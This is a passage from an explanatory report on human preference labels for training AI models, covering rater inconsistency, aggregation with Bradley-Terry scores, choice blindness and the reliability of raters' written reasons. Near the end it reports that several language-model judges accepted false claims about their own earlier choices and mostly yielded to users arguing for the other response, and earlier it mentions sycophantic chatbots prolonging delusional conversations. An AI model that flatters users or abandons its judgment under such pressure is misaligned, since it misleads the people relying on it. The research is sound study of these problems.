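The rater judges D within minutes of reading it, but the tenant might threaten the landlord with the seven-day rule before discovering that it doesn't exist.

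To study how preferences relate to real engagement, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They also asked language models to write answers for each level. When asked for a higher level, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable phrasing, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes.

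The researchers then had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones and choose which they would like or endorse. The AI answers won 60.4% of 134 comparisons, though people judged them less human-like in 93.3%. So people tended to choose answers written in a different style from those that win votes online. This suggests a gap between pairwise preference and engagement but doesn't measure it, because nobody posted the AI answers to see how many votes they would get. A vote is also a quick reaction that doesn't show whether the answer helped anyone.

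Longer use is no better than a choice as a sign of benefit. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Some harms may also appear only over weeks, as the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests.

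Annotators' preferences sometimes agree with how people use a product. In *SkillChain* (2026), annotators preferred the updated version of a shopping assistant in blind comparisons covering five kinds of request. In a live test with about 80,000 daily users, the share of responses that people read to the end rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of people returning within seven days rose by 1.6 points. This result comes from one product, and *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) rightly advises developers to measure the link between offline scores and live results instead of assuming it.

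Developers could also collect ratings after users have seen the results of following an answer. *RLHS* (2025) did this by simulating those results. Training on these later ratings left simulated users better off than training on immediate ratings, although it produced lower immediate satisfaction. With real users, each label could take weeks to collect.

### What counts as a wrong label

Whether a label is wrong depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence or exercising authority. If a rater picks B as best because a thorough answer seems more respectful, that label could be wrong under one role and right under another.

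| Role | The label is wrong if | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have picked another answer | Agreement with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | The facts are otherwise | Expertise, and agreement between raters |
| Evidence about what a community thinks | It misreports the community's view | Whether the raters represent the community |
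| Authority | No outside answer can show that it is wrong | Whether the selection was fair and representative |

OpenAI treated InstructGPT's raters as extensions of its researchers and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff for hiring. A rater in that role who picked the longer response made a mistake if OpenAI wanted short answers. But if the labels are meant to survey a community's preferences, the same choice may correctly report an unusual opinion, and removing it because most raters disagree would make the survey less accurate.

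When raters have authority, their choice itself gives the developer a reason to act, as a vote does. The choice still has to reflect a reasonable view of the question, so a careless click or a misread instruction presumably wouldn't count. Coyne considers this role incompatible with the first. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with it can't then claim that the public decided, and that claim would hide the company's responsibility for the result.

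Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Raters who must judge whether an answer is "helpful" don't know whether to follow company policy, their own view or the public's. They may also understand the word differently, so each can be consistent while answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

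Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. Knowledgeable raters would check facts, people who represent the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative group would decide how a model handles political controversies. The company could settle matters of style. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each quality counts, but a single overall label already contains a hidden weighting. A developer who has collected only best-worst labels can't separate the qualities afterward.

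### When a combined score fits nobody

Suppose five raters rank the answers A, B, C and another five rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. Equal scores would also fit raters who had no preference, but all ten of these raters have a clear one.

A combined score can also contradict the majority. Suppose instead that six raters rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. If every rater judges every pair, six of the ten prefer A to both B and C, and all ten prefer B to C. A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 14 and C wins 4. The fitted model puts B first and gives it a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of raters prefer B to A. The model would have put A first if C had not been included.

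Sometimes there is no majority favorite. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these three majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a remedy from voting theory. A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with the probabilities set so that, on average, no alternative would beat the drawn response in a majority vote. Each answer gets a third of the probability in the circle, and A gets all of it in the example with ten raters. In the paper's simulations, adding a third option made standard RLHF stop choosing the majority winner, while the lottery kept choosing it. But a lottery that always gives A does nothing for the four raters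 who like A least, so it solves the problem of irrelevant options but doesn't settle how much weight a minority should get.

### Where choices are informative

Most of these problems are smaller when one answer is clearly better. Raters are less likely to split into opposed groups or produce circular preferences if nearly everyone agrees, and a decoy is less likely to reverse a large difference.

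Strong preferences also tend to match other judgments of quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the strength of raters' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two responses. About 93% of strong preferences were for pairs whose ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on a five-point scale. Raters still consistently favored one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so comparisons also captured something the ratings missed, though a preference for one side of the screen may explain some of this.

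Choosing also takes little effort, because the rater doesn't have to write a better answer or define what makes an answer good. The developer doesn't need a formula for a good answer either. Four of the five raters in the worked example marked D as worst, possibly for different reasons. A developer deciding between a model that often writes answers like D and one that rarely does can use those labels without knowing the reasons.

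## Whether raters repeat their own choices

Rater 3 in the worked example picked B as the best deposit answer. If the same rater would pick A next week, the label is weaker evidence of what they want than it appears. Developers rarely find out, because they usually ask each rater about a candidate set only once.

Test-retest consistency is how often a rater gives the same label when they see the same item again. It limits how well any model can predict the labels. Suppose a rater who compared responses A and B many times would pick A 80% of the time. Two labels from this rater would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reward model that always predicts A would be right 80% of the time, and no model could do better.

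A developer can observe only how often labels match. If raters repeat 68% of their choices, the best possible accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if raters choose the same response 80% of the time on every pair, and 68% if they always repeat themselves on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. These figures assume that raters don't remember their first answers, because remembering would make them look more consistent than they are.

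A consistent rater can still be a bad one. Someone who always picks the longest response without reading it would pass any retest.

### Answers without opinions

The idea that people answer questions they have no opinion about comes from political surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

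Other people have reasons for their answers but work them out only when asked. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a larger prize. People often chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so asking differently can produce a different preference. Similarly, a rater might pick response A over response B in a comparison but give B a higher score on a slider, because scoring makes them think about how much each response covers.

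A third problem, which retesting doesn't detect, is that people understand the same word differently, as with the three readings of "helpful" in the previous section. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups, and Vandenberg and Lance reviewed ways to test for this in 2000.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels may not record preferences. They accept that some inconsistency is harmless. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on those labels can be reasonable. They are more concerned about raters who have no preference and about choices that depend on wording or position.

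### Retests of pairwise choices

The retest most similar to ordinary preference labeling is small. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had first rated "slightly better".

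This is low given how much the setup favored consistency. Participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. The researchers also screened 100 response pairs per person and kept the 15 where the model's memory of the user made the clearest difference. However, participants could answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

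With only 75 judgments, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the judgments came from ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. If the 73.9% repeat rate is about right, the best possible accuracy on strong preferences is roughly 74% to 85%. The study's reward model reached 72.8%, so it may have had little room to improve.

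In larger retests, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and their features reordered so that the repeats would be hard to notice.

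Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs designed to be easy, and 86 to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time, so this result is closer to the 68% in the memory study than it looks. Misclicks explain little of the inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

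On one pair, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, yet the average participant made their own usual choice 86% of the time. A near-even split therefore doesn't show that individual raters have no preference.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment and analyzed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when they found the choice difficult. People who took longer to decide were somewhat less consistent, and so were people who seemed to weigh more features.

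The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see whether their priorities changed. The steadiest participants relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them, though choices alone can't show why. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they value, or they may have been working out what they thought, which would favor the later answers. The least steady participants changed both their answers and their apparent priorities. Models trained on each person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one.

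These studies described each kidney patient with a short list of features, whereas a rater comparing AI responses has to find the relevant differences in the text. That extra work could make choices less consistent. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time in four language-labeling tasks. Its review of the field also found that researchers rarely report how often people agree with themselves.

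### Identical greetings with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing datasets. Among PRISM's 100-point slider ratings, they found 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given on nearly identical prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of these pairs. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

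The 20% figure is a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves, because in more than half of the 136 pairs the prompts matched but the responses didn't, and people can reasonably score different responses differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate at the same level of similarity, about 55% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). Since PRISM showed several responses to each prompt, many of those pairs may be two different responses to the same prompt.

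That leaves 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, and an average difference of 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases by what probably caused the difference:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including all 18 greetings and similar exchanges.
- They classed 14 as preferences formed while answering. One participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
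- They put four down to confusion or inattention, as when someone gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- They classed one as a real but unsettled opinion.

These categories depend heavily on the researchers' view of what people could have preferences about. They called the greetings non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to like such a reply more on one occasion than another. But PRISM participants rated responses alongside others, so they might have given a plain greeting a low score when it appeared next to a warmer one. Some of the identical responses may also have been on screen together. PRISM's later turns paired two responses from the same model, and one of the 44 cases is a reply about tips on investing the user's money, which is unlikely to have come up word for word in two conversations. If identical responses were shown together, their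 different scores were not a change of mind over time.

A retest rate also can't be calculated from the 44 cases, because the analysis included only ratings that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues chose this threshold because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings. In one analysis of their second dataset, a stricter threshold based on each rater's own variation cut the rate of inconsistency from 37% to 15%. These results also come from ratings, and a person can give different scores on two occasions and still rank the responses the same way.

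### Equivalent prompts and the 18.6% figure

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They saw only the prompts, not responses to them. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and checked whether each person rated both alike. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

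| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts are better evidence of individual inconsistency than the reactor prompts, because their average ratings were almost equal but more than a fifth of participants rated them very differently. One person rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0, which is hard to defend, but the average ratings of those two prompts differed by 15 points. Participants as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

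The paper claims that for 18.6% of the prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To measure inconsistency for this claim, the team grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, instead of using repeated or equivalent prompts. They then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random set of that person's ratings varied.

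Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 can therefore look inconsistent on this measure, while one who scores both 80 looks consistent.

To test how inconsistent raters affect majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five put it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two; removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Many of the prompts were borderline, so some verdicts would probably change with any half of the raters, but the simulation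 had no random half for comparison.

The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the data toward permissive judgments. Another possibility is that raters who distinguish mild prompts from serious ones give the mild ones lower scores. The researchers say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen recruits.

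### How the question changes the choice

Wording can also change people's choices even when their goal stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths. One path might pick up a coin but head away from the destination, while the other picks up nothing but heads toward it. The first path has the better score so far, but the second reflects better decisions.

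The researchers gave three groups of nine people different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Compared with the first question, the second moved choices toward the path with the better score so far. The effect was small but statistically significant. The third question had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the paths by the quality of the decisions.

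Training had a stronger effect. Groups of ten people learned to calculate either the score so far or the quality of the decisions, and each group's choices moved clearly toward the standard it had learned. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the simpler standard carried over. Those who had learned the harder standard reported more difficulty focusing.

In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was instead toward judging the quality of the decisions. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to test the effect of the new wording.

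These groups were very small, and comparing paths in a game is different from comparing pages of text. Some evidence suggests that wording matters for text too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. They suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, which depend partly on how the questions are asked.

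### Whether more labels would solve the problem

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers already know how to handle unreliable labels. If raters share a preference for A and each picks it 80% of the time, the majority of five labels will favor A 94% of the time. Developers can also extend the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how reliable each rater is or how difficult each item is.

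This works well for random inconsistency. If raters have no preference between B and C and choose at random, the two responses will end up with about the same score, as they should. These labels cost money and add little useful training signal, but they don't bias the model.

More labels don't help when inconsistent choices lean the same way. If a question about "immediate outcomes" moves everyone toward B, a thousand labels would only make the developer more confident in B. The same is true if raters without an opinion tend to pick the longer response. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single model of noise can't handle all these cases because they need different remedies. A developer might drop labels that reflect no preference, rewrite a question that people misread, and keep labels that reflect a real difference in values.

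This argument is sound, but their evidence that inconsistency has a direction comes mostly from the measure based on harm themes, which is open to the objection above. The wording experiments are better evidence for that claim. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about changes over time. A developer has to know which kind of change has occurred before choosing a training method. Methods that tolerate random errors suit people whose answers fluctuate, while giving more weight to recent choices suits people who have changed their minds.

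Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. The kidney studies support this, since people who almost never changed their answers on easy pairs still did so on hard ones.

### Adding repeated items to a labeling project

A basic check of whether raters repeat their own choices adds little to the cost of labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

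They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to compare two ordinary raters. If a rater's true consistency is 75%, a test with 16 repeats has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 repeats, as in the example, the margin is about 8 points. In a project where each person labels only 20 items, a 5% repeat rate gives one item per person, so the developer can estimate consistency for the whole group but not for individuals.

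The kidney studies suggest repeating both easy and difficult items. A rater who changes their mind about whether D, with its invented law, is worse than A may not be reading carefully. One who changes their mind about B and C may like them equally, and removing that rater would be a mistake. Swapping the positions of the responses makes repeats harder to recognize, but then a changed choice could also come from a preference for one side of the screen. Keeping the original order for half of the repeats would help separate that preference from a change of mind.

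For best-worst labels, it makes sense to check the best and worst picks separately. A rater who chooses at random from four responses will repeat each pick 25% of the time, and both picks about 8% of the time. None of the retests above used best-worst labels, so a developer would have no published figure for comparison.

Repeated items can't show how raters understood the question, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some raters about how they understood it and how they reached their judgments.

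## Whether written reasons report what caused the choice

The rater in the deposit task wrote, "A tells me what to do first, and D sounds made up." The first half might report what caused the choice, in which case the rater would have chosen differently if A had not given a first step. Or it might only describe something the rater noticed. A does give a first step, so the remark is true even if the rater chose A for being short. The rater might also have chosen on a general impression and thought of the first step only when the text box appeared, to justify the choice.

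A reason's wording doesn't show which of these it is, and one sentence can be more than one of them. A developer who wants to predict raters' next choices needs to know what caused the earlier ones, but an accurate description can be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause. For example, "D sounds made up" gives the developer grounds to check D's seven-day rule, whatever led the rater to mark D as worst. A defense shows only what the rater considers an acceptable reason.

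### The stockings experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passersby in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying to influence choices with smell.

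In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, seeing a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as "My mother uses Tide." That may well have been true, but it doesn't explain why students who had seen the word pair said "Tide" more often.

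Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using general theories they share with other people, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, sheerness sounds like a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the right does not. These theories are often correct, so people can give the right reason without observing their own thinking.

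If so, an observer who knows the same theories should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then estimated how each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who had not read the application guessed what effect such details would have. The table shows how closely participants' estimates matched the real effects and the observers' guesses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

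| Judgment of the applicant | Match with the real effects | Match with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what should count, and observers were equally accurate. Each correlation is calculated from only five points, one for each detail. The correlations also use averages across participants, so they can't show whether particular people knew what had influenced them.

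The theory implies that raters' reasons are most reliable when a developer learns least from them. Anyone could guess that raters would reject an answer for inventing a law. A developer would learn more from hearing about influences that nobody would guess, but Nisbett and Wilson expected people to miss those. Their examples include an item's position, its contrast with the item before it, and the absence of something. A rater who likes A because it doesn't lecture the tenant might therefore credit something that A does contain. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, which is another reason to doubt PRISM's practice of asking about a choice after the whole conversation.

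Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their paper. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence may also have been one of several causes, so a shopper who mentioned something else could have named a more important one.

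### Evidence that people know their own reasons

Researchers spent much of the 1980s refining the comparison with observers, without a clear result. According to *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), one difficulty was that nobody could specify how access to one's own thinking should affect the accuracy of a report. Two people can give the same correct answer even if one remembers it and the other guesses.

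*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stockings experiment tested the wrong thing, arguing that skeptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without knowing that its position had biased the comparison. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the developer needs to know what biased the choice.

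*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people can report what drove their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Each person's correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists who read a description of the task with homes had predicted 0.44.

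About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating the weights accurately. They still did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the participants seem to have known something that observers could not infer from their choices. Participants were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their full method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

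These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of the attributes, and the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. A rater comparing two responses has no such list, and may not think of length or position as something that could have affected the choice. People may know fairly well how they weigh the considerations they have in mind and still miss an influence they never considered. Participants also gave ratings that summarized 100 choices, which is a different task from writing a sentence about one choice.

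Even with a list, the result may not hold for every kind of choice. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices. Random guessing among the nine attributes would give 11%. But each participant made only 27 choices, too few to estimate the nine attributes' weights precisely, so some of the mismatches may come from estimation errors.

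### Choice blindness

Both kinds of study compare what people say with statistical patterns across many choices. A more direct test is to ask people to explain a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

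Participants objected at once in 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting every sign of detection, including remarks in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had chosen, for example by citing a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

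Independent judges rated the explanations for swapped and real choices as equally detailed, emotional and confident. Johansson and colleagues (2006) repeated the comparison on 391 new explanations, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and again found very few differences. This similarity may mean that people invent reasons for their real choices too, or only that accurate and invented reasons look alike. Even in the second case, someone who has only the text would have difficulty telling them apart.

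*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice changes to their stated moral opinions, which they might be expected to guard more carefully than a preference between strangers' faces. The study used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers about moral principles and current controversies. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked.

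#### Whether people notice and keep quiet

A participant who sees the wrong photograph may notice but not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, and the software swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and picked out 84% of those the software had swapped. Their pupils also widened more at swapped photographs than at correct ones, including when they did not object.

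People who kept quiet about the wrong pictures often thought that they had pressed the wrong key, that the software had failed, or that the pictures were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never objected, eight admitted making up reasons for the picture on the screen.

Across this experiment and a second one with faces, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 135 of the 206 swaps they didn't report, or 66%. The share was 83% for the color photographs but only 29% for the faces, which are hard to remember. In the second experiment, more than a third of the pairs that participants later identified as swapped had not been swapped, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Participants' pupils widened even at swapped faces that they neither reported nor recognized later. The researchers treat this as a sign of noticing, but pupil widening doesn't show whether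 the person was aware of anything wrong.

Petter Johansson, who led the original study, told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with participants had ruled out a fear of speaking up. But silence about a mismatch does seem to depend partly on trust in the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

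A written reason that praises the wrong item defends a choice the person did not make, whether or not they noticed the swap. The dispute over noticing matters mainly for the remedy, because a person who noticed could be encouraged to speak up, for example with a button for reporting that the screen shows the wrong response.

### Swapped AI responses

Wu tested choice blindness in preference labeling in the same project as the experiments with reversed training labels. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of those ten pages showed the response the rater had rejected.

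Raters pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, leaving 91% undetected. Wu's margin of error, from 86% to 94%, treats the 200 cases as independent, but they came from only 50 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Thirty-nine people pointed out none of their four swaps, but nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. As in the pupil study, some people apparently noticed more than they reported at the time.

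Wu then sorted the 200 reasons by which response they drew on:

| What the reason drew on | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | A remark about Columbus's plans, which only the chosen response covered |
| The response on the screen | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
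| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater wrote that this response "provides specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness. The written reason is fluent and refers to the text in detail, but it supports a false answer that the rater had just rejected.

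The table makes raters look less suggestible than the 91% figure does. Among the undetected swaps where the reason was specific enough to trace, 62% of reasons fit the response the rater had originally chosen. These raters missed the swap, perhaps because they wrote from memory without reading the new page closely, but their reasons still described something they had noticed in the response they preferred. Only 21% of the reasons clearly defended the wrong response, and the vague ones could have accompanied any choice.

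#### Limits of the experiment

The responses came from HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset, and were at most 500 characters long (roughly 80 words). Longer responses might be easier to tell apart, or harder to remember. Many of the pairs also seem to have been close, because participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Someone with no preference between two responses has little reason to reject the other one, and the task didn't record how much better participants thought their chosen response was.

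The page where raters wrote their reasons showed only one response, with no identifying letter. Many labeling platforms keep both responses visible, so a rater could spot a swap by looking at both. Raters may also have trusted the heading over their own memory, like the people in the pupil study who thought they had pressed the wrong key.

The scoring was also strict: a rater who criticized the displayed response was not counted as detecting the swap unless they said it was the wrong response, though some of these raters may have noticed. Language models did the scoring, and two of them agreed perfectly on which raters had pointed out a swap, which is easy to check. Deciding which response a reason draws on is harder. Wu checked every classification by hand, and a further review of the reasons assigned to the displayed response led to 13 changes, a large number for a category that ended up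 with 42 reasons. Human coders have not independently confirmed the result.

The experiment shows that a fluent reason does not prove that the recorded label is the rater's own. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary labeling software doesn't swap responses. But if a bug reversed A and B before the reason page appeared, many raters would write a sensible defense of the wrong response. A developer who checked whether each reason fit the recorded label could have found at most 87 of Wu's 200 swaps: the 69 where the reason drew on the original choice and the 18 that raters pointed out. The check should work better when the software shows the right response but records the wrong label, because the rater is then explaining the choice they actually made.

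#### The same test on AI judges

Wu also told 15 language models, all older than the current generation, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33% of cases. Removing the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation significantly raised acceptance in four models. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user openly argued for the other response, the 13 models with usable results agreed at a median rate of 91%, so replacing human raters with these models would not have made the labels less open to influence.

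### Whether giving a reason changes the choice

So far, raters have chosen before giving their reasons. Some evidence supports the earlier concern that asking for reasons first pushes people toward whichever choice is easiest to explain.

Timothy Wilson, of the stockings experiment, and Jonathan Schooler tested this in 1991 with strawberry jams. Students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of reasons they can put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them, and then adjust their preference to fit.

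Students can disagree with experts about jam without misjudging their own taste. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how satisfied people were later with their choice. Participants chose a poster to take home. Those who first explained what they liked and disliked about the posters tended to choose different ones from the other participants, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

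In all three experiments, people thought about their reasons before they chose, so the results are evidence against asking for the reason first. They are weaker evidence about the usual order, in which raters write the reason after the software has recorded the label. The experiments also involved jam, courses and posters, where more careful thought could not reveal a factual mistake like D's invented law.

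Explaining a choice could affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face as the one they had chosen preferred it in later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues think such changes may come from people knowingly changing their minds and from fading memories, and they mention studies with conflicting results. In ordinary labeling, a rater who has just defended response A for being short may then favor short responses to stay consistent.

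A developer can measure the combined effect by asking a random half of the raters for reasons and comparing the two groups' labels. Asking the same raters for reasons on only some items is a weaker test, because raters who expect to be asked may prepare a reason for every item.

### Reasons that raters did not write

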